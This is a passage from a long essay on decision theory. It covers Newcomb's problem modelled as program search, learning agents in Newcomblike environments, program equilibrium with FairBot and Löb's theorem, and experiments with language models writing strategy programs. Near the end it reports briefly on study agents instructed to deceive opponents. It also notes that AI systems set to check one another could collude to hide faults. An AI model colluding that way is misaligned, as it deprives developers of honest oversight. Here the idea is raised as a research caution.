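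Several commenters answer that every theory of choice has such jumps. If a hotel slowly raises its price, at some point one more penny makes a traveller choose another hotel. Demski adds that CDT's advice can switch when an agent becomes slightly more confident in one causal account of her situation than in another.

This answer works if dependence comes in degrees. Suppose the agent gives probability q to the prediction matching whatever her function returns, and probability 1 − q to the contents of the box being independent of what it returns. One-boxing is then better by q × $1,000,000 − $1,000, so the advice switches when q is 0.1%. At 0.09% two-boxing is better by $100, and at 0.11% one-boxing is better by $100. Although the advice changes abruptly, the values of the options change smoothly, as they do for the traveller.

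If a process either computes her function or doesn't, the values jump as well. Two-boxing is better by $1,000 just before the change, and one-boxing is better by $999,000 just after it if the predictor is perfect. A small change in a hotel's price has no such effect. FDT therefore needs dependence to grow gradually along MacAskill's series, but Yudkowsky and Soares provide no way to measure it. An agent's uncertainty could supply the probabilities in some cases, but not if she already knows every physical detail of the process and is unsure only about what counts as computing her function.

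## Can a written program stand in for a real agent?

Someone who writes a decision problem as a program doesn't have to find out whether a twin or a predictor computes the agent's function, because she can stipulate it. The agent becomes a policy program, which takes observations and returns acts. The rest of the world becomes an environment program. It takes the policy as its input, runs it wherever the story needs a choice from the agent, and returns the agent's payoff. Choosing well then means finding the policy with the highest payoff:

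best policy = argmax Env(policy), over all policies

The account of FDT as program search that appeared in June 2026 presents FDT as simply this rule. Its prisoner's dilemma against a twin looks roughly like this:

```
twin(policy):
    mine = policy()
    theirs = policy()
    return payoff(mine, theirs)
```

The agent gets 10 if she and her twin both cooperate and −5 if they both defect. If only she defects, she gets 20, and if only her twin defects, she gets −20. The search tries two policies, one that always cooperates and one that always defects. The environment runs each policy twice and returns 10 for the first and −5 for the second, so the search picks cooperation. The environment never returns 20 or −20, because each policy gives the same answer both times.

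The search runs a different program in the same place, which is clearer than imagining that a fixed algorithm returns something it doesn't return. This approach is close to Taylor's idea that an agent who acted otherwise would have had different source code.

But the search takes the environment as given. An agent that runs the search itself, using this program as its model of the world, and then cooperates gets 10 if the other player reasons the same way and −20 if the other player always defects. The line "theirs = policy()" is a claim about the other player, and running the search doesn't test it. For a brother who shares only some of the agent's reasoning, the method doesn't specify what that line should be.

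### Overwriting the choice

Newcomb's problem has the same structure. The environment runs the policy once to get the prediction and again to get the choice, and returns $1,000,000 for one-boxing and $1,000 for two-boxing. The program-search account then gives a second version to represent CDT, in which something outside the policy replaces its output after the prediction:

```
newcomb(policy, override):
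    prediction = policy()
    closed_box = 1,000,000 if prediction is "one box", otherwise 0
    choice = policy()
    choice = override()
    return closed_box, plus 1,000 if choice is "two boxes"
```

| | Policy returns "one box" | Policy returns "two boxes" |
|---|---|---|
| Override returns "one box" | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Override returns "two boxes" | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

This is the usual table for Newcomb's problem, with the policy in place of the contents of the box. Two-boxing is better in both columns. On the program-search account, CDT and FDT therefore differ about what the environment is, not about how to choose in it. CDT is right if an agent can depart from its policy while running, without the predictor foreseeing it, and FDT is right if the agent can choose only its policy. On this account, such a departure is like a cosmic ray that strikes a one-boxing machine and makes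 it take both boxes.

Causal theorists don't have to accept this description. Barnett's *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action* cites James Joyce's view that interventions are best thought of as suppositions, with no special connection to human powers. Even if a causal theorist is certain that she will do whatever her program returns, she can still ask what the second box would add to the money already there, and the answer is $1,000. She and a defender of FDT could agree on every line of the version without an override and still disagree about what to do.

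The two programs show that the winning choice depends on what their author lets the search vary. One-boxing wins if the search varies only the policy, and two-boxing wins if it varies the override. Neither program contains a reason to vary one rather than the other.

The statistician Radford Neal reaches one-boxing without choosing a policy at all. In *When to take one box, when to take two*, he assumes that an accurate enough simulation of a person's thoughts would itself be conscious. Each time the environment runs the policy, somebody then believes that she is standing in front of the boxes, and she can't tell whether she is the real person or the simulation. Suppose she gives each possibility a probability of 1/2 and wants the real person to have the money either way. If she is real, one-boxing loses $1,000. If she is the simulation, it puts $1,000,000 in the box. The causal advantage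 of one-boxing is

1/2 × $1,000,000 − 1/2 × $1,000 = $499,500

so CDT recommends it. The version with an override misses this because it gives the override only to the second run. The argument does depend on her concern for the real person. If she wouldn't care about him in case she is the simulation, CDT recommends two-boxing again.

Neal also shows that the runs needn't match if a policy can be random. Suppose the predictor runs three simulations and goes by the majority. The best policy is to take both boxes about once in 6,000 times. On average, this earns $1,000 ÷ 6,000, or about 17 cents, from the second box, and loses about 8 cents because two of the three simulations might take both boxes. The net gain is only about 8 cents, but it shows that an agent and her simulations needn't be treated as making a single choice.

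### Changing the predictor

To make the predictor fallible, the author adds a line that reverses the prediction with some fixed probability. The average payoffs then equal the values EDT assigns, so one-boxing is still better unless the predictor is barely more accurate than chance.

If the predictor reads only a correlated trait, the program needs a line that looks up the trait in place of "prediction = policy()". Neal describes a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, where a predictor is right 80% of the time. He might use church membership lists, library borrowing records or bowling scores. Suppose he goes by descent, half the town belongs to each group, and 80% of one group one-box while 80% of the other two-box. The prediction line no longer calls the policy, so two-boxing pays everyone $1,000 more.

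| What the prediction is based on | One-boxing | Two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| The policy, without error | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| The policy, right 80% of the time | $800,000 | $201,000 |
| Descent, right 80% of the time | $500,000 | $501,000 |

The last two predictors have the same record, so someone who has only watched them work couldn't tell which program to write. Yet the two programs lead to opposite recommendations.

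Many predictors fall between these cases. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* considers one who reads eye movements, body language or brain activity, which a person's way of deciding might partly affect. If giving people a one-boxing policy instead of a two-boxing one raises the chance of a full box by d, one-boxing has the higher expected payoff when d is more than 0.1 percentage points. In principle, somebody could measure d by teaching different theories to randomly chosen people and recording the predictions. FDT lacks a plausible measure of dependence, and this would provide one, though it captures the effect of learning a theory rather than of a single act.

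Whoever writes the policy must also state how many people get it. In what Neal calls an impersonal Newcomb problem, the contents of the box depend on the majority choice in some population, such as the adults of Toronto. One Torontonian has almost no influence on the majority, so she does better by taking both boxes. But a designer who could install the same policy in every Torontonian should make them all take only one box.

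### What the program leaves out

The environment receives the policy's complete text, but nobody has the source code of a person. Neal thinks even a detailed simulation of a person's brain might not be enough to predict her, because a slight inaccuracy could change the result. A program on an ordinary computer is easy to copy, and if its surroundings are artificial too, somebody can predict the program perfectly by running the copy in advance. Neal doesn't assume that the right decision for such a program is also right for a human.

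A written program and a real agent also differ in their inputs. The empty brackets in "policy()" mean that both runs get no input, but a person's decision might depend on whether she recalls a certain memory or whether her pencil breaks during a calculation. The programming method helps here because the author has to specify every input. In MacAskill's Bomb case, for example, the predictor's simulation would have to run either policy("bomb") or policy("no bomb").

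People can also change their minds. Neal's statement of Newcomb's problem gives the person plenty of time to think after the predictor has filled the boxes, and she may reach a conclusion she had never held. In a program, this would be like running an old version of the policy for the prediction and a new version for the choice.

A person may also fail to do what she has decided. Suppose a predictor reads her policy perfectly, but 5% of the time she takes the wrong number of boxes by mistake. She then averages $1,000,050 if her policy is to one-box and $950 if it is to two-box. These mistakes are the closest people come to the override. A one-boxer gains $1,000 from each mistake, but nobody can decide to make one.

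Finally, the search picks from a list of policies, whereas a person may not know which procedure she is following. MacAskill points out that no human brain could do the calculations of CDT, EDT or FDT at every moment, so people mostly rely on rough rules. What a person knows about herself can also make the program's probabilities wrong for her. Neal discusses a story in which an oracle called Cassandra is right 99% of the time. A contestant recalls that Cassandra asked her only whether she was a graduate student in philosophy, and she knows that philosophy students nearly always take both boxes. She can infer that the closed box is almost certainly empty, so one-boxing is worth far less than $990,000 to her. A program that sets the predictor's accuracy at 99% represents an agent without this information.

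### Judging acts and judging designs

An environment program, like bounded optimality, ranks designs for an agent. Whether the best design shows what it is rational to do is a separate question. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* addresses it by distinguishing a criterion of rightness from a decision procedure. In chess, checkmate is the standard for winning, but a player who thought only about checkmate would play badly. She does better by following rules such as not bringing her queen out too early. Similarly, a person could always act rightly by utilitarian standards without having heard of utilitarianism, and learning about it might make her act worse.

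MacAskill regards CDT and EDT as criteria for judging acts, and thinks Yudkowsky and Soares mostly defend FDT as a procedure. A good procedure can produce a wrong act. He proposes applying CDT separately to acts, rules and characters. In a prisoner's dilemma, defecting can then be the right act even though being a cooperative person is better, for instance because others can recognise cooperators and prefer to deal with them. He also expects the best procedure to code into an AI to be much messier than any of the three theories, and to depend on the AI's surroundings and computing power.

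Barnett likewise separates the ideal theory of rational choice from the theory it would be best to program into an AI. An engineer choosing what to program could ignore a case as far-fetched as Bomb on the grounds that no AI will ever face it, but a theory of ideal rationality still has to cover it.

Abram Demski, replying to MacAskill, argues that a decision problem should always come with a definite account of how agents get into it. We can then judge agents by how well they do across all the situations that account allows. The story of Bomb gives the predictor's error rate, which implies that agents who would take Left hardly ever see a bomb. An environment program that begins before the prediction includes all those agents. Requiring such an account is useful, but an author can also write a program that begins with the bomb already in Left, and in that program agents do better by paying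 $100 for Right. Demski could object that the predictor does nothing in that program, so it represents a different problem, but then the disagreement about Bomb becomes one about where the program should start.

A difficulty with MacAskill's proposal is that the character an agent should have can lead to acts she shouldn't perform, so she can't satisfy both standards. MacAskill is right that this isn't a contradiction, because the two standards apply to different things, but an agent who has to act now needs one answer. In *Decision Theory and Rationality*, José Luis Bermúdez describes guiding action as one of decision theory's three roles and argues that a theory can't play one without playing the others. A reviewer in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* isn't fully convinced.

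The proposal also evaluates a character by its future effects. Before a predictor decides whether to offer someone a bet, the proposal would favor her becoming the sort of person who pays if she loses. After she has lost her last bet, however, being that sort of person does her no further good.

Some researchers compare decision theories by their results. Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, has agents that follow FDT, CDT and EDT compete, and argues for adopting whichever theory gets the most utility. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* evaluates which theory a policy-maker should promote by comparing the average utility if everybody followed each one. When people's beliefs are accurate and a theory affects them only through the acts it recommends, CDT does at least as well as EDT. The second condition can fail in Newcomb's problem,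 because the predictor may respond to the theory itself.

A causal theorist can accept all these scores, since CDT itself recommends designing agents that one-box in future problems. But she still denies that the best design determines what an agent already facing the boxes should do.

### Programs that learn

The search can try policies because it is given the environment, whereas a learning program has to discover the payoffs by acting. Early results seemed to favour one-boxing. Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles*, found that standard learning programs reached the solution with the highest expected utility, which in Newcomb's problem means one-boxing if the predictor is good enough.

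*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) showed that this depends on what the predictor predicts. The paper studied programs that keep an estimate of each action's average reward and increasingly choose the action with the higher estimate. In its version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows only the probability p that the program one-boxes, and predicts one-boxing with probability p. The closed box holds 10 or nothing, and the second box holds 5.

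If the program one-boxes 90% of the time, one-boxing earns 9 on average and two-boxing earns 14. The program therefore two-boxes more often, and the closed box is full less often. When the program one-boxes only 10% of the time, the averages are 1 and 6, so two-boxing still looks better by 5. The program ends up always two-boxing and earning 5, although always one-boxing would have earned 10.

This follows from a general theorem. If such a program keeps trying every action, it can settle only on a ratifiable policy, meaning one where each action the program takes is best given that it follows that policy. Always two-boxing is the only ratifiable policy here. A program that stopped exploring early might keep one-boxing, but only because it hadn't discovered that two-boxing pays more.

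Bell and colleagues note that in most versions of Newcomb's problem, the predictor forecasts the action itself with a fixed accuracy. If the accuracy is high, one-boxing earns far more on average, so the same kind of program would learn to one-box. The program doesn't reason about causation in either case but responds to the average payoffs, which depend on how the author wrote the predictor.

In other problems, these programs can learn the best policy. Bell and colleagues tested a version of Death in Damascus in which meeting Death in Aleppo still scores 5, meeting him in Damascus scores 0, and avoiding him scores 10. Death goes to each city with the same probability as the program does. The best policy is to choose Aleppo two-thirds of the time, and it is also the only ratifiable one. Programs that started out choosing almost at random reliably learned this policy over thousands of runs,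 as long as they reduced the randomness slowly. In a form of rock-paper-scissors where a loss scores -10 and a win scores only 1, the programs kept drifting between moves. Bell and colleagues suspect that the programs never settle in this game, but haven't proved it.

In *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues use environments that simulate the agent and base rewards on what it would do in hypothetical situations. An agent usually has to take its own behaviour into account to do well. Oesterheld (2019) considers an agent that tries to maximise a score from an overseer, who bases the score on the expected value of each act. The overseer needs a decision theory to calculate that value, so what the agent does depends partly on the overseer's theory and partly on its own.

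A more recent program avoids the failure of 2021 by evaluating policies instead of actions. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built an agent that can consider several hypotheses without giving them probabilities, and that picks the policy with the best worst-case result. In their Newcomb's problem, the closed box holds $10 or nothing and the second box holds $1. If the predictor has accuracy α and the agent one-boxes with probability p, the agent's average payoff is

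10 × [p(2α − 1) + 1 − α] + (1 − p)

This rises with p if α is above 0.55, and the agent one-boxed above that accuracy and two-boxed below it. At an accuracy of 0.9, always one-boxing is worth $9 and always two-boxing $2. Aryal and colleagues say that their agent makes the right choice for the right reason. But they gave it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn, and its worst-case reasoning seems to have made no difference. It solved the problem as the program search does, by comparing policies in a prewritten environment.

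An agent would need a different kind of trial to learn that its environment responds to its policy. Bell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that picks a careful or an aggressive style at random each morning. Other drivers don't know which style it is using that day, so they treat it the same either way, and careful driving looks best. Once drivers learn that such cars are always careful, they may cut in front of them, making the cars' journeys longer. To discover this, the car would have to drive carefully long enough to become known for it.

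## What happens when programs that can read each other play games?

A self-driving car wouldn't need to build a reputation for careful driving if other drivers could read its program. In the 1980s, economists began to study games between programs that read each other, because of a problem about rational players in general.

*Modeling Rational Players* (Binmore, 1987) starts from the lack of an agreed notion of equilibrium for games in which a move can reveal information. The economist Ken Binmore could name at least ten rival notions, each with a serious claim to be the right one. Which one is right depends partly on what players conclude from an unexpected move, and that depends on how they reason. Binmore therefore argued that a theory of rational players must model their reasoning by treating them as computing machines. He explored what this involves in the essay's second part (Binmore,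 1988).

In *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues quote Binmore's objection to assuming that one's opponents reason as one does. He compares a player who assumes this to a bridge expert who usually loses but explains that he would have won if the others had played correctly. Binmore adds that if the players are Turing machines, we can suppose that they exchange Gödel numbers, which encode their programs, before they play.

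### No program always finds the best reply

Anderlini (1990) proved in *Some notes on Church's thesis and the theory of games* that no Turing machine always plays the correct strategy given its opponent's choice. So even a rational player that can read its opponent's program can't always work out the opponent's move and choose the best reply.

Matching pennies shows how this can happen. Suppose a program M wins by matching its opponent's coin and always returns the winning side. Its opponent X runs M on X's own text, waits for the answer and picks the other side. So M loses, unless it never returns a move. X has the same design as the contrarian in Lloyd's proof, but here being contrary is how it wins. Anderlini also extends the theorem to games in which every machine is an economic optimizer, and traces the results to the fact that it is impossible to always determine whether a player is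 rational.

This argument does not apply to the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, because defecting is the best reply to either act. But Nachbar and Zame (1996), in *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games*, proved that in many repeated games where later rounds count for less, including the repeated prisoner's dilemma, some strategies that a program can play have no best reply that a program can play. So a program can be unable to play a best reply even against a single opponent whose strategy is fully known.

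Economists had often modelled players as finite automata, machines with a fixed number of states. Every automaton has a best reply that is also an automaton, but finding it may take a Turing machine. Automata are also very limited. *Bounded rationality of restricted Turing machines* points out that none can follow the rule "defect if and only if the other player has defected more often than cooperated", because this requires counting without limit. Nachbar and Zame's result means that players modelled as Turing machines can't always find and play their best replies either.

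No program can be a perfectly rational player, if that means making the best reply to whatever the opponent does. But if each round counts for 10% less than the one before, the rounds after the hundredth together make up less than 0.003% of the total weight, so a program that plans the first hundred rounds by trying every sequence of moves loses almost nothing. The results count against perfect rationality as a standard for programs, but not against looser standards such as bounded optimality. Reflective oracles avoid the problem in matching pennies, but no program can replace them.

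### Programs that recognise their own text

In the prisoner's dilemma, letting programs read each other can help both players. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied a game in which each player submits a program, and each program reads the other's text before it acts. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither player could do better by submitting a different one. LaVictoire and colleagues trace the best-known example to papers by R. Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988, and call it CliqueBot:

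```
cliquebot(opponent_text):
    if opponent_text is the same as my_text: return cooperate
    otherwise: return defect
```

With the payoffs used earlier, two CliqueBots get 2 each. If one player switches to any other program, the remaining CliqueBot defects, so the player who switched gets at most 1.

A causal decision theorist can approve of submitting CliqueBot, because the text she submits affects what the other program does. But as Critch observes, programs of this sort benefit from their decision to cooperate when the opponent reads their code, which happens before they make that decision. LaVictoire and colleagues therefore compare the game to Newcomb's problem. Binmore, who had proposed the exchange of programs, still considered cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma irrational.

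CliqueBot cooperates only with programs that match it character for character. If one programmer renames a variable or adds a space, two programs that behave identically will defect against each other. A programmer could give CliqueBot a list of acceptable opponents, but she would have to anticipate each of them.

A more flexible program might simulate its opponent and copy the result. But if two such programs meet, each simulation starts another, as it did for Bob and the forecasting machine, and neither program ever returns a move. One remedy is to give each program a small chance of cooperating without simulating anything. If that chance is 5%, the chain of simulations ends after 20 levels on average, and every program above copies the cooperation. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, credits Caspar Oesterheld with identifying this kind of simulation as the robust way to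 reach program equilibrium.

### Cooperation by proof

Another remedy is to replace simulation with proof. FairBot cooperates if it can prove, in Peano arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. If Peano arithmetic proves only truths, no program can exploit FairBot, because FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

The outcome when two FairBots play each other is less obvious, because each one's choice seems to depend on the other's. Vladimir Slepnev showed in an unpublished 2012 draft that they cooperate. LaVictoire and colleagues give a proof that doesn't assume the two programs have the same text. Let A be the sentence "the first FairBot cooperates with the second", and B the sentence "the second FairBot cooperates with the first".

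1. If B is provable, the first FairBot finds the proof and cooperates. So if B is provable, A is true.
2. In the same way, if A is provable, B is true.
3. Suppose "A and B" is provable. Then A and B are each provable, so both are true.
4. The theory can carry out this reasoning, so it proves that if "A and B" is provable, then A and B are true.
5. By Löb's theorem, the theory proves "A and B". Each FairBot finds the proof it needs, and both cooperate.

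This is the same mechanism that makes an agent take $5 instead of $10. In both cases a proof makes its own conclusion true by changing what a program does, but here the result is good for both players. The result is also an equilibrium, as *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) sets out to show. A player who replaces FairBot with a program that defects against FairBot gets 1 instead of 2.

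FairBots can cooperate even if they are written in different languages or use proof systems that differ in some of their axioms. But FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone, although it would score 3 instead of 2 by defecting. LaVictoire and colleagues prefer PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against CooperateBot.

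They defend this treatment of CooperateBot by comparing it to the common cold. A cold virus could "defect" by mutating into a form that hospitalizes its victim, but it almost never does. Nobody concludes that the victim owes it to the virus to infect other people. They admit the example is facetious, and it works only if the other player's welfare doesn't matter to us.

### Limited searches and their surprises

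FairBot as described needs an oracle to tell it when no proof exists. Critch instead gives it a limit of k characters, so that it searches only proofs up to that length and defects if it finds none. Two copies of this bounded FairBot still cooperate when k is large enough, because the proof required by the argument from Löb's theorem then fits within the limit. The proof's length depends mainly on how many characters it takes to write k, which is far fewer than k itself. A trillion, for example, takes only 40 binary digits.

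Few people expect this. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) report in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* that they put the question to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty over several talks. After five minutes of small-group discussion, about 95% predicted that the search would run out and the programs would defect.

Critch and colleagues describe several related programs. One of them, CUPOD, seems kinder than FairBot because it cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. It never exploits anyone. Yet two copies of CUPOD defect against each other, because a proof that they defect would make them defect, and so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. The table gives the results when the limit is large.

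| Program | It looks for a proof that | If it finds one | If not | Against a copy of itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded FairBot | its opponent cooperates | Cooperates | Defects | Both cooperate |
| CUPOD | its opponent defects | Defects | Cooperates | Both defect |
| CIMCIC | if it cooperates, its opponent does too | Cooperates | Defects | Both cooperate |
| DIMCID | if it cooperates, its opponent defects | Defects | Cooperates | Both defect |

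The size of the limit also matters against simple opponents. With a limit of 10 characters, CUPOD cooperates with a program that always defects, because even an easy proof takes more than 10 characters. With a limit of a billion, it finds the proof and defects.

These results extend to programs that don't cooperate with certainty. Critch and colleagues also consider a program that looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q, and then cooperates with probability q itself. Two such programs both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, which is 90% when q is 0.95.

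In 2022 the three researchers couldn't prove what happens when the bounded FairBot meets CUPOD. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, settled the question for a proof system in which swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout any proof gives another proof of the same length. The same swap turns FairBot into CUPOD, so one must cooperate and the other defect when they meet. Since nobody can exploit FairBot, FairBot must defect and CUPOD must cooperate.

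Duclaux and colleagues also found a mistake in the 2022 paper, which stated that DIMCID cooperates with CooperateBot. With a large enough limit, DIMCID defects against every program. Suppose there is a proof that DIMCID defects. Then "if DIMCID cooperates, its opponent defects" is also provable, because the "if" part is provably false. DIMCID finds a proof of that statement and defects. By Löb's theorem, it is therefore provable that DIMCID defects, whatever its opponent does. The proof DIMCID finds is spurious, like the one about the $10 bill.

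Duclaux and colleagues checked their results in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify proofs. AI agents wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines. The proofs settle 69 of the 78 pairings among twelve programs. The other nine depend on an open question about how long a proof must be to show that the proof system contains no short contradiction. Whether two bounded PrudentBots cooperate or defect depends on the same question, because a bounded PrudentBot has to prove that some of its opponents' searches fail. Researchers therefore can't yet predict what some programs of only a few lines will do, even with the complete code.

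### What carries over to people and to AI systems

*Math for AI safety* notes that programs can be transparent to one another in a way that people can't. Someone can promise to cooperate with anyone who will cooperate with her, but the promise isn't the mechanism that produces her act. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if each player can always substitute a program that looks the same to the other player but acts differently, the pure equilibria have the same outcomes as when nobody can read anything. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players therefore defect. People are in this position if they can change their minds without anyone noticing.

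Partial information about an opponent can be enough for cooperation if it is harder to fake. Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations of eight kinds of program, in which the kinds that earned more became more common. Each program received only probabilities for which kind of opponent it faced. In one version, programs cooperated if the probability of facing an opponent they would cooperate with was at least 80%. When the signals removed 47% of the uncertainty about the opponent, mutual defection was the only equilibrium outcome. At 48%, full cooperation became an equilibrium, and every simulated population reached it. With a threshold of 50%, cooperation required signals that removed 14% of the uncertainty, and with a threshold of 100%, it required full transparency.

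These thresholds apply to one small set of programs and one kind of signal. They also depend on an assumption about the pairings that the proofs don't settle, and under the opposite assumption there is no single threshold. Duclaux and colleagues don't think all cooperation is good. If developers have AI systems check one another, the systems could collude to hide faults.

Critch and colleagues think their results may apply to institutions, which can open their rules and records to inspection. They imagine two organisations, each with a policy of cooperating once it knows the other will. After inspecting each other, the organisations sign a statement predicting that both will cooperate. The prediction is circular but can still be valid, because reading it triggers the policies that make it true. By the same reasoning, organisations that cooperate unless they expect betrayal could start to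 defect once they understand each other well. Critch and colleagues therefore suggest that an institution move from this CUPOD-like policy to a FairBot-like one before it reveals its workings. The theorems apply to organisations only by analogy, because staff can reinterpret or ignore a policy.

AI systems come closer to the model, because their developers can copy and share their code. But LaVictoire and colleagues acknowledge that even artificial agents would rarely have access to an opponent's code. A player must also know that the code it has read is the code its opponent will run. And reading code is much easier than proving what it will do. Glass describes an open tournament in 2013 in which programs written in an ordinary programming language received each other's source code. The top three ignored it and played at random. Critch and colleagues' programs search for proofs in alphabetical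 order, which takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof. The researchers point out that two FairBots could finish in a fraction of a second if they tried the right proof first, but this works only for opponents their programmers had in mind.

### When language models write the programs

Language models can read ordinary code without proving anything about it. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested how well they do this on 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models had to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers removed the comments and replaced the strategies' names, and 84% of the time when they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. The models were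 less accurate on strategies that involved chance.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of one model, Kimi-K2, write programs to play each other. A match had ten stages, and in each stage each agent submitted a Python program that could read its opponent's code. The two programs played ten rounds of either a prisoner's dilemma or a game about collecting coins on a grid. Before writing a new program, each agent saw its opponent's previous one. The researchers told some agents only to maximise their score, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to deceive where it helped. They ran each pairing ten times.

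The agents' programs made the most use of the opponent's code in the first stage and much less afterwards. The agents themselves kept adapting, and another model classified only 9.9% of the later programs as showing no response to the opponent's previous program. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents moved to simple variants of tit for tat. Deceptive agents did not substantially outscore their opponents. In simulated evolution based on the scores, plain score-maximisers took over the whole population in the coin game, whereas either the cooperative or the deceptive agents could take over in the prisoner's dilemma.

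This is good evidence that language models can write programs that respond to an opponent's code. It is weaker evidence about program equilibrium, because over the ten rounds of each stage a program can reward and punish its opponent without reading any code, as tit for tat does.

Glass replaced the programs with short documents in ordinary English, each describing a strategy. In his game, one player has a sum of money and either shares it equally with the other or keeps it all. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads both players' documents and determines whether the first player's strategy implies sharing or keeping the money. In the first tournament, each of nine strategies played each role against every strategy, including itself. The winner was Mirror, which shares if and only if the recipient would share with it. Selfish, which never shares, came last because the only strategy that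 shared with it was one that shares with everybody.

When Mirror meets a copy of itself, both sharing and keeping the money are consistent with its rule, just as cooperation and defection both seemed possible for two FairBots. Löb's theorem implies that two FairBots cooperate. In Glass's tournament, the language model's answer was that the two copies of Mirror would share, but there was no proof that this was the only possible answer.

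Glass argues that his game is closer to ordinary life, where people learn about a person or an organisation by investigating rather than by reading source code. That is true of how players learn about each other. But an investigator can be deceived, whereas a document in the tournament is its author's strategy and so can't misdescribe it.
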